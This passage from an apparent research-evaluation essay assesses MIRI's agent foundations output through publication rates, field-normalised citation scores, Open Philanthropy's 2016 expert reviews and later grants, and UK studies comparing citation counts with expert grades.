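Lewis's estimate roughly holds with whole counting, at the bottom of his range, but not with fractional counting, unless the Norwegian figure also used fractional counting. He didn't name his source, but an official evaluation from that period suggests whole counting is the right choice. Aksnes (2012), in *Research in Information and Communication Technology in Norway*, measured publications per full-time equivalent and gave each department full credit for any paper that one of its researchers had co-written.

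Lewis may also have counted more kinds of paper. He referred to peer-reviewed technical work in general, and MIRI's technical output in these years also included "Safely Interruptible Agents" and seven workshop papers. Adding these brings the total to 15 papers, or 0.95 per person-year even with the larger headcount. Including workshop papers therefore affects the rate more than the choice of headcount does.

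Some differences between MIRI and a university department make the comparison less fair. Aksnes left PhD students out of the person-years, so the figures understate the labour behind papers that professors write with students. On the other hand, he didn't subtract the time professors spend teaching. He also warned that newly appointed researchers look less productive than they are, because papers appear long after the work. MIRI had hired most of its team since 2014, so this affects it more than most departments. Counting papers from their first release adds the articles by Critch and by Kosoy and Appel to the total for 2014 to 2016, making nine papers, or 0.57 per person-year with the larger headcount.

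An average for so few people also depends heavily on individuals. Fallenstein co-wrote six of the seven papers, while Yudkowsky, LaVictoire and Critch co-wrote none. Leaving out Yudkowsky, who also spent time writing for the public, would raise the figure from 0.54 to 0.71, but leaving out members who didn't publish raises any group's average. Norwegian output is also uneven. In Kifinfo's *Women publish more than people think*, Aksnes reports that the most productive 10% of researchers earn more than 40% of the points in Norway's publication scoring system. Such differences average out in a large department, whereas one extra paper would have added 0.08 to MIRI's rate.

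The rate fell just after the years that Lewis studied. MIRI had seven researchers in March 2017 and planned to hire more, but the TARK paper was its only core conference paper that year, so the rate was at most about 0.14 per researcher. The decline was partly deliberate. According to MIRI's review of 2016, Soares considered the time spent writing up results one of the year's main mistakes, and MIRI planned to write fewer papers in 2017. Lewis's figure was about right for the earlier years, but it was already too high for MIRI's current output when Dunja complained in 2018.

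Comparing output per person also doesn't answer Dunja's question about money. Dunja defined efficient research as the most knowledge for the least time and cost, and wrote that €1.5 million usually pays for a team of five for five years. At Lewis's Norwegian rate, such a team would write 12 to 25 papers, at €60,000 to €120,000 each. MIRI raised about $5.1 million from 2014 to 2016, or roughly $730,000 for each core conference paper. That overstates the cost, because the money also paid for workshops, outreach and offices, and MIRI didn't spend all of it on agent foundations. Even so, the gap is large enough that MIRI could publish as many papers per person as Norwegian computer scientists and still publish far fewer per dollar.

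A comparison with other AI safety groups would be more useful to a funder. The closest thing to one is *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database* (Riedel and Deibel, 2020), which covers about 360 papers that 17 organisations with some focus on safety had produced since 2016. It splits credit for each paper equally between organisations instead of authors, so MIRI would get half the credit for the grain of truth paper rather than two-thirds. Riedel and Deibel compared total papers and citations, not output per researcher, which favours large organisations. They also warned that borderline papers can dominate the citation counts, as the seven boundary works could in this report.

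The choice of papers can also favour some groups. A commenter on the database noticed that it included one paper by a PhD student, Dan Hendrycks, but left out another from the same year with four times as many citations. The main difference was that the first had co-authors at DeepMind, one of the 17 organisations.

### Comparing citations across fields

Citation counts need a further adjustment because authors in some fields cite far more papers than authors in others. According to *A field- and time-normalized Bayesian approach to measuring the impact* (2024), biomedical papers often have more than 50 references, while mathematics papers typically have fewer than 20. If a field stayed the same size and its authors cited only each other, the average paper would eventually receive as many citations as it gives. The average mathematics paper would then receive fewer than 20 citations and the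 average biomedical paper more than 50, even if both were equally good.

Field normalisation corrects for this by dividing a paper's citations by the average for papers of the same field, year and type:

normalised score = citations of the paper ÷ average citations of comparable papers.

A score of 1 is average for the field, and 1.1 is 10% above average. The year matters because older papers have had longer to collect citations, and the type matters because surveys get more citations than ordinary articles. One could also divide by the average for the paper's journal, but *The normalization of citation counts based on classification systems* (2013) argues against this, because it is easier to beat the average in a journal with little reputation. Under that method, Kosoy and Appel's article would probably be compared with a lower average than Critch's simply because of where it was published.

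The score of Critch's article depends heavily on the field it is compared with. The article had 3 citations in April 2024, by the publisher's count. ETO's *AI safety*, a page from a project that tracks research on new technologies, gives an average of 48.1 citations for AI safety articles from 2019 to 2024 with at least one American author. By that standard the article scores 3 ÷ 48.1, or 0.06, which is very low. The true score would be somewhat higher, since the publisher's count is incomplete.

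But *The Journal of Symbolic Logic* is a logic journal, and citation averages for a field like logic are harder to get. For the sister report, *Research in Mathematics at Norwegian Universities* (2012), Aksnes took the averages from a database that his institute had bought from Thomson Reuters. Critch's article has three citations, so it would score 1.5 if logic articles from 2019 averaged 2 citations by April 2024, and 0.5 if they averaged 6. It could therefore be below average for AI but above average for logic, if the logic average is below 3.

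Whether logical induction scores above or below average for AI safety depends on which country's average is used. Its merged total is probably between 35 and 44 citations. Dividing this by the American average gives a score between 0.73 and 0.91, which is below average. ETO's average for articles with a German author is 32.3, which gives a score between 1.08 and 1.36. Neither comparison is quite fair, because the result dates from 2016 and has had longer to collect citations than the articles used to calculate the averages.

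When a group has few papers, a single highly cited one can also decide its average score. If each of the 11 archival papers belonged to a field with an average of 10 citations, and ten of them had 4 citations each while the last had 150, the ten would score 0.4 and the last would score 15. The group's average would be 1.73, far above the norm, but without that one paper it would be 0.4. These numbers are invented, but real citation counts are lopsided in the same way. A large university has thousands of papers, so one of them barely changes its average.

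Using percentiles, another of the methods in *Evaluating Journal Quality* (2016), reduces the effect of a single highly cited paper. For example, a comparison can count only whether each paper is among the most cited 10% in its field, so a paper with 150 citations counts no more than one that just qualifies. With 11 papers, though, each one still changes the group's share by about nine percentage points.

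Whole counting can distort the average too. A paper written by three groups counts three times. If joint papers tend to attract more citations, the typical group will then seem to be above average. For this reason, *Field-normalized citation impact indicators and the choice of an appropriate counting method* (2015) recommends fractional counting for normalised scores. Whole counting suits the comparison with Norwegian output, so a careful study of MIRI would need both methods.

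Much of the core list can't go into such a calculation anyway. Aksnes included only journal articles in his citation analysis of computer science, although he noted that conference papers are an important part of the field. His rules would exclude eight of the 11 archival papers and every report and preprint. Google Scholar can't supply the averages for these papers because it has no list of fields, as *Evaluating Journal Quality* points out.

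The least arbitrary option is probably to compare each paper with the field of its own venue, which is logic for Critch's paper, philosophy for "Cheating Death in Damascus" and AI for the grain of truth paper. Aksnes handled departments that publish in several fields in much the same way, by weighting each field's citation average by the number of papers the department published in it. But authors choose their venues, and Critch's paper would have been compared with a much higher average if he had published it at a machine learning conference.

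Another method avoids choosing a field by looking at the citing papers. *A systematic empirical comparison of different approaches for normalizing citation impact indicators* (2013) calls it citing-side normalisation. In a simple version, a citation from a paper with 20 references is worth 1/20 and one from a paper with 50 is worth 1/50, so nobody has to decide whether logical induction belongs to logic or AI. This suits agent foundations better than a fixed list of fields, and there are few enough citing papers to do it by hand.

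## Checking the counts against expert reviews and other signs of influence

Citation counts only record what later authors put in their reference lists. In 2016 the grantmaker Open Philanthropy took a more direct approach by asking a dozen experts to read some of MIRI's best recent work. Ten years later, we can check whether the results they liked are also the ones that have been cited.

### The 2016 review

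MIRI picked five results from the previous 18 months, all on agent foundations. One was the ITP paper, *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* (Fallenstein and Kumar, 2015). The other four were about logical uncertainty: logical induction, an early draft of Kosoy's work on optimal estimators, and two preprints from April 2016, "Inductive Coherence" and "Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays".

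These five aren't a fair sample of the field's best work. Open Philanthropy asked MIRI to favour work by newer staff, to learn what an additional researcher would contribute. It also wanted to avoid older results that Paul Christiano might have worked on, since he was one of the reviewers. This may explain why the list lacks the papers on Löbian cooperation and reflective oracles, both of which he co-wrote.

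Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei reviewed the work as Open Philanthropy's technical advisers. The outside reviewers were seven computer science professors and one graduate student. Two advisers and two outsiders read each of the four written results, except the ITP paper, for which Open Philanthropy found only one suitable outsider. MIRI had not yet written up logical induction and wanted to keep it confidential, so only Christiano and the programme officer Daniel Dewey assessed it, after an in-person presentation. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's agenda. The advisers and staff then met for a day to compare their impressions.

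They asked how much progress MIRI had made and whether the problems it worked on mattered for AI safety. Internal and external reviewers found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive", though the ITP paper was a notable exception. The advisers compared the total to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor, and they thought a supervised student would be substantially more productive.

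That looks like little output for the roughly seven full-time researcher-years MIRI had between January 2015 and mid-2016, judging by when its staff joined. But the five results leave out much of what those people did, including the grain of truth paper, and several of the authors weren't full-time staff.

The advisers mostly didn't think solving the agenda's problems would be crucial. They agreed strongly that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. Open Philanthropy called its low opinion of the agenda's potential "particularly tentative", and noted that Christiano, who had thought about these topics longest, tended to be the most optimistic. Half of those 20 years have passed, and the most capable AI systems all come from deep learning, so that condition looks likely to be met. By 2024 MIRI's own leaders had similar doubts.

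Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 after deciding against $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have paid for four to six more researchers. It thought any annual figure from zero to $1.5 million was defensible. Its main reason for giving anything was that its judgment might be wrong, since few people were clearly qualified to assess research that MIRI had pursued for years almost alone. It also wanted more researchers and a wider range of approaches in AI safety, and it credited MIRI with describing the problem of aligning AI with human values early and in detail. Part of the money compensated MIRI's senior staff for the time they had spent on the review.

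### What the reviewers wrote

Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) contains the outside reviews of the ITP paper and the two preprints, and some of the advisers' reviews.

The ITP reviewer was impressed by how far Fallenstein and Kumar's method could extend a chain of trust. If a formula can be proved inside the copied logic by assuming that n nested large cardinals exist, then it is true as long as n + 1 of them exist. A program could therefore approve a successor, which could approve its own successor, and so on for n generations. The reviewer knew of no earlier general-purpose proof checker that could do this to any chosen depth. The reviewer roughly estimated that 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project immediately, but thought one of them could probably finish it in well under a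 year. The reviewer's main reservation was that nobody had tried the method on a self-updating program. Fallenstein and Kumar also didn't seem to have built a working proof checker inside the logic, which such a program would need.

One of the advisers thought this was the most impressive MIRI work they knew of and still rated it "less promising than usual" as safety research. The adviser expected future AI systems to reason mostly by heuristics, and so rarely to be affected by obstacles to proving theorems about themselves. Another adviser found it about as promising as other safety research. Citations from people who work on proof checkers could confirm the outside reviewer's opinion of the paper, but they wouldn't show how promising it is as safety research.

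Outside reviewers were less enthusiastic about "Inductive Coherence". It describes a procedure that gives a mathematical statement f a probability M(n, f) at stage n, and this probability converges as n grows. The paper adds a requirement that the probabilities respect certain logical relations before they converge, for instance in an endless sequence of statements where each implies the next. The first reviewer pointed out that the algorithm's running time grows as a double exponential in n. The reviewer also suspected that nobody could calculate how far M(n, f) still was from its final value, which would make the number hard to use in a decision. And if f can be neither proved nor refuted, it isn't clear that the final value means anything. The reviewer found the general area exciting and MIRI's researchers smart, but thought they had "no real computer science sensibilities". The second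 reviewer wanted natural examples where this algorithm gives sensible probabilities and earlier ones don't.

The online learning preprint did worst. It is about a forecaster who predicts the results of long calculations and gets each answer only after a delay. If the answer to question n takes about eⁿ steps to arrive, only about log T answers are in by step T, so no method can reliably work out which of several experts to follow. Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor therefore assumed that one of the experts already makes the best possible predictions, and gave an algorithm that eventually matches that expert. One reviewer thought a competent graduate student could derive the main results in a day or two. The other thought a specialist would need a couple of weeks, plus a month or two to write a correct proof, because the preprint's proofs had gaps. One step, for example, applied a probability bound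 that holds for a fixed number to a number that was itself random. Taylor issued errata for the preprint later that year.

### MIRI's predictions and reply

Before the reviews began, Open Philanthropy asked MIRI to predict them. MIRI expected that, without time for much more discussion, reviewers would be unimpressed whether or not MIRI had made real progress. If that were right, the reviews would be weak evidence of the work's quality. In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers*, Soares (2016) published the odds he had given for each paper.

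He did well on "Inductive Coherence", giving a 60% chance that outside reviewers would rate it "meh". He was wrong about the ITP paper. He gave it only a 10% chance of a "good", because he expected most readers not to understand it and a few to dismiss it as impossible under Gödel's theorems. He also said he would be quite surprised if reviewers found serious technical flaws, and one of them did. These two errors weaken MIRI's excuse, because one outside expert recognised an unusual paper as good without months of discussion, and another found a real problem that had nothing to do with missing context.

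In his reply, Soares accepted many of the criticisms. He agreed that neither preprint was particularly compelling on its own and that "Inductive Coherence" lacked natural examples. He was interested in how the two fitted together. One gave a way to respect logical relations between statements, and the other gave a way to learn statistical patterns, such as the frequency of each digit in π. The simplest methods for doing each seemed incompatible, and attempts to combine their advantages led to logical induction.

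One reviewer doubted that the online learning preprint would lead to significant further work, but according to Soares, it had already contributed to MIRI's best-known result. A citation index would show that contribution as a self-citation at most.

He was less troubled by the complaint about speed. Earlier ideal methods of induction couldn't run on any computer, so he took the new method's double exponential running time mainly to mean that it could, "which is progress". He also defended MIRI's choice of problems. He thought questions that don't suit the standard methods of computer science might be fairly easy, and that MIRI's most interesting findings came from "picking low-hanging fruit on strange branches".

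Soares and the advisers disagreed more fundamentally about relevance, on two points that more citations wouldn't have settled. Both expected people to build the first smarter-than-human systems without a principled understanding of how those systems reason, but Soares thought this would make alignment much harder than the advisers expected. He was also more hopeful that basic research could change what kind of AI came first.

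### The 2017 grant

A year later, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, two and a half times as much per year as before. The main reason for the grant was a very positive review of logical induction by an anonymous machine learning researcher with an outstanding reputation in that field and an interest in AI safety. At least one of Open Philanthropy's close advisers also rated this person as outstanding. Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone with comparable credentials who was as excited about MIRI's research. It had also made several other AI safety grants by then, so it worried less that a large one would look like an endorsement.

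Open Philanthropy was still sceptical, given the balance of its advisers' opinions. But it now thought there was a much stronger case that the research had a "nontrivial chance" of being extremely valuable, and it aimed to cover about half of MIRI's budget.

The new review didn't contradict the outside reviews of 2016, because none of those reviewers had seen logical induction. Giving one enthusiast a lot of weight also makes some sense for a funder who expects most projects to fail and a few to matter enormously. But anyone who asks enough experts will probably find an enthusiast. If one expert in ten would be excited by a mediocre body of research, the chance of finding at least one among 13 is 1 − 0.9¹³, or about 75%. The one-in-ten figure is invented, but the example shows why the number of experts a funder has consulted matters.

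### Do the praised results have more citations?

| Result | Soares's odds of "good" from outside reviewers | Verdict | Publication | Citations found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical induction | None given | No outside review in 2016, very positive review by 2017 | Short version at TARK, 2017 | Probably 35–44, sources undated |
| ITP paper | 10% | Impressive | ITP, 2015 | 10 (SciSpace, June 2026) |
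| Optimal estimators | 25% | Very mixed | Journal, 2020 | – |
| "Inductive Coherence" | 20% | Clear and apparently correct, but unexciting | Preprint only | – |
| Online learning with delays | 8% | Weak, with gaps in the proofs | Preprint only | – |

The two results that experts praised are the only two with a citation count, so it's impossible to tell whether they are cited more than the others. The dashes mark missing counts, not zeros. For example, the bibliography site Researchr lists no citations of the paper by Fallenstein and Kumar, but it also lists no references from the paper, so it evidently has no citation data for it.

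Even a complete table would be hard to interpret. Logical induction largely replaced the two preprints, so later authors had good reason to cite it instead. Logical induction's lead over the ITP paper may also be due to a larger audience. Ten citations could be a respectable number for a project that only about 20 people in the world were ready to start.

The publication record fits the reviews somewhat better. dblp lists the two less successful preprints only as arXiv papers, whereas Kosoy and Appel published a much longer version of the optimal estimators draft in a journal. Other referees had apparently been unenthusiastic about "Inductive Coherence" too. Soares expected its reviews to resemble "the IJCAI reviews", so MIRI had probably already submitted it to IJCAI, a leading AI conference, without success.

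SciSpace lists five of the works that cite Fallenstein and Kumar. Three are technical papers on formal methods (the use of logic to specify and check software), one is a survey of proof engineering, and one is Tom Everitt's thesis on making artificial general intelligence safe. Most of these works therefore come from the field whose researchers could best judge the paper technically, though the titles alone don't show what they took from it.

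A shared subject does not show influence either. In *HOL in HOL*, Benzmüller and Kirchner (2026) ask what a logic can prove about a copy of itself, which is close to the question behind the ITP paper. They show that the proof checker Isabelle/HOL can prove, with no extra assumptions, that a basic version of its own logic is consistent, as long as that version has no axiom of infinity. When they add a strong form of the axiom, the proof requires assuming that a large enough universe of sets exists. Fallenstein and Kumar faced a similar limit, since each new level of trust required assuming another large cardinal. But in their introduction, Benzmüller and Kirchner credit John Harrison's earlier proofs, work by Kumar with three other co-authors, and a later project called Candle. People in formal methods know Kumar for more than one paper on this subject. To show that the ITP paper influenced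 a later result, one would need to find a definition or technique in that result that first appeared in the ITP paper.

### How well citations match expert judgement elsewhere

The best evidence on this comes from the UK, where panels of experts regularly grade research from every university and the government uses the grades to distribute funding. In the 2014 Research Excellence Framework (REF), panels gave each work up to four stars for originality, significance and rigour. The Higher Education Funding Council for England (HEFCE) then compared the stars with 15 indicators, including citation counts, for 149,670 submitted works.

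HEFCE's *The Metric Tide* (2015) concluded that no single indicator could directly replace the panels. Even in the best case, a quarter of an indicator's predictions were false positives. Citation counts matched the panels' grades less well for recent work, which had had little time to be cited. Two-thirds of the indicators had their highest correlation with the grades in clinical medicine.

For individual papers, the correlations between indicators and grades were mostly about 0.2 to 0.4, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. A correlation of 0.4 is weaker than it may sound. If grades and citations both followed bell curves, the probability that the more cited of two randomly chosen papers was also the better one would be

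½ + arcsin(r)/π,

where r is the correlation. This gives 56% for a correlation of 0.2 and 63% for 0.4. A coin toss gives 50%. Real citation counts are too lopsided to follow a bell curve, so these figures are approximate. A very large gap in citations is also more informative than a small one.

Citation counts and expert reviews agree much better on whole departments, because good and bad luck partly cancel out across many papers. Most British studies have found correlations of about 0.7, for which the formula above gives 75%. In the 18 fields of the 2014 exercise where citation data covered at least 75% of the submissions, the average correlation was 0.81. The funding each department would get under the two methods correlated at 0.995, partly because large departments get more money either way. Eleven archival papers are too few for luck to cancel out as it does in a large department, so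 agreement for agent foundations probably falls between the levels for single papers and whole departments.

How closely citation counts match expert grades also depends on the discipline. *Artificial intelligence technologies to support research assessment* (2022) reviews an analysis of 112,201 works from the UK's 2001 exercise. Departments with more citations had significantly better grades in most of the sciences, but not in most of the social sciences and humanities. In most biomedical fields, the correlation ranged from 0.57 to 0.82. *In which fields are citations indicators of research quality?* (2022) used individual grades from the 2021 exercise and found a positive relationship in every field, though it was very weak in some. No field had a citation count above which every article was excellent.

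A low citation count for "Cheating Death in Damascus" would therefore be weaker evidence of its quality than a low count would be for a medical paper. For the rest of the core list, data are often missing. HEFCE could link only works with a DOI, which covered 93% of submissions in mathematics and 91% in computer science, but only 60% in philosophy. The works it couldn't link earned significantly different grades from the others, so HEFCE warned against assuming that the two groups were of the same quality. This method would miss most of the reports, drafts and notes on the core list.

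When citations and experts disagree, the experts may be wrong. Dix's *Citations and Sub-Area Bias in the UK Research Assessment Process* compared the 2014 grades in computer science with citations and found signs that the panel had systematically favoured some branches of the subject over others. Such bias is a concern for agent foundations, whose papers could go to specialists in logic, learning theory or AI. The two outside reviewers of the online learning preprint disagreed about whether it built on earlier research. One thought the problem was too new for that, and the other listed nine related works, some of which the preprint had missed.

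Two widely used statements give advice on these problems. The Leiden Manifesto, which five specialists in research evaluation published in *Nature* in 2015, recommends using numbers to support expert judgement, never to replace it. It also recommends judging a group by its own mission, allowing for differences between fields and avoiding false precision. The San Francisco Declaration on Research Assessment (DORA), which came out of a 2012 meeting of journal editors and publishers, says not to use a journal's impact factor (roughly, the average number of citations to the journal's recent articles) to judge the quality of an individual article. It also says to give credit for other outputs, such as software and datasets.

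Open Philanthropy's review followed most of this advice. Experts read the work itself, including a paper whose main product was software, and MIRI could check the summary before publication and answer the reviews. The advice about missions doesn't necessarily favour MIRI, however, because MIRI wanted to reduce the risks of advanced AI, and the advisers were most sceptical about whether its work would do that.

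DORA's warning applies well to Critch's article, since the journal's reputation was no guarantee that the proof was complete.

### Influence that leaves few citations

MIRI had its own idea of success. In an email that Soares included in his reply, Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that most of the benefit comes from stating a problem so clearly that other people can see it is unsolved. His example was an AI's off switch. At first people only joke that holding the switch might be dangerous. Progress starts when somebody realises that nobody knows how to make an AI indifferent to whether people use the switch. Stuart Armstrong's first proposal for this failed completely, but Yudkowsky still counted it as a lot of progress because later students would know that they had to fix it.

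Yudkowsky also expected the techniques that eventually worked to have very simple cores, perhaps three paragraphs long, which reviewers would think they could have come up with themselves. People often absorb ideas like that without citing anyone. This makes the claim hard to test, since the ideas would also go uncited if they had gone nowhere.

One possible sign of influence is the spread of the word "corrigibility", the title of one of the boundary papers. AI developers now use the word for systems that accept correction, in documents that may have no reference list. The word's use alone is evidence only that the name caught on. Stronger evidence would be a laboratory testing a model against the paper's five requirements or using its shutdown button example. The best evidence would be a design decision that the developers traced to the paper. Even then, they might have made the same decision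 without it, since anyone who runs an AI system eventually needs to switch it off.

Open Philanthropy knew that MIRI had written publicly and in detail about value alignment as early as 2001, when very few others were paying attention to it, and its advisers generally agreed that MIRI deserved some support for this. But writing about the idea early doesn't prove that later researchers got it from MIRI. Those researchers' early drafts, emails and acknowledgements could show where they got it.

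This sort of influence can also be harmful. Open Philanthropy believed that MIRI's undiplomatic communication had often made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of the alignment problem, or reluctant to work on it for fear of being associated with MIRI. Citation indexes don't record researchers who stayed away for that reason, but interviews with people who considered the field and turned it down might show how common this was.

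Teaching is easier to document. A seminar at Cambridge devoted a session to the method of Garrabrant and colleagues, presenting it as a way to decide how strongly to believe an unproved conjecture when related results support it. A mathematics blog introduced it through heuristics that number theorists use, such as the estimate that a random number near N is prime with probability about 1/ln N. In both cases, the idea reached people through a problem they already recognised. Showing that it changed anyone's research would require finding later work by the audience that used the method or its market-based definition.

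The audience inside the community is larger. LessWrong's page on the method of Garrabrant and colleagues lists a 2021 introductory guide by Mark Xu with 152 points and a 2022 guide for software engineers by Alex Flint with 163, where points are a weighted total of readers' votes. People were evidently still learning the method five or six years after it came out, and a citation index would miss nearly all of them. But a vote takes one click, and many of the voters probably already took MIRI's problems seriously, so a hundred votes would be weaker evidence of influence than one reader applying the method to a new problem.

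An encyclopedia entry is a better sign of acceptance by a discipline, because its author has to decide which theories a newcomer needs. If a philosophy encyclopedia explained FDT alongside causal and evidential decision theory, that would show a specialist considered it part of the subject. Inclusion alone wouldn't show that FDT had changed anyone's mind, but one could compare older and newer versions of the entry to see whether the accounts of the two standard theories had changed in response to FDT's examples.

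The people who worked in the field may matter more than any of its papers. Jan Leike, who co-wrote the grain of truth paper, later led alignment teams at OpenAI and Anthropic, and Hubinger also joined Anthropic. Open Philanthropy credited MIRI with inspiring or helping several other researchers. MIRI also gave substantial early support to the Center for Applied Rationality and to SPARC, a programme for talented secondary school students.

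Agent foundations may deserve only part of the credit for these careers. Leike was working on ideal agents such as AIXI before he wrote a paper with MIRI's researchers, so he might well have ended up in alignment anyway. The fairest test would compare people whom MIRI's workshops or fellowships narrowly accepted with people they narrowly rejected. If the accepted group went into AI safety much more often, MIRI could reasonably take credit for the difference, though the test wouldn't show whether the theorems or the people they met had attracted them.

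### Citations without influence

Some citations record no influence. One reviewer of "Inductive Coherence" said that, as a journal referee, they would ask for a comparison with E. Mark Gold's research on language identification. If "Inductive Coherence" had included a paragraph to satisfy such a referee, Gold would have gained a citation from a paper he had not influenced. Citations to the related works that the online learning preprint had missed would likewise have recorded no influence.

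Agent foundations papers probably collect citations like this too. The proof engineering survey that cites Fallenstein and Kumar has to cover a whole field, and a doctoral thesis like Everitt's normally includes a long review of earlier research, so either could have cited the paper for completeness. Authors also cite a well-known paper just as a label for a topic.

A citation adds one to the count no matter how much the citing paper depends on the cited work. A simple way to check that dependence is to remove the citation and see what else in the paper would have to change. Kusum's proof about predictable bits would fail without reflective oracles. Conitzer and Oesterheld's argument would be the same if they had left "Cheating Death in Damascus" off their list of alternatives to the standard decision theories.

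The check can also miss influence. An author may get the idea for a project from one paper and then cite a later, clearer one for the theorem. Someone who first learned about logical uncertainty from "Inductive Coherence" would now almost certainly cite "Logical Induction".
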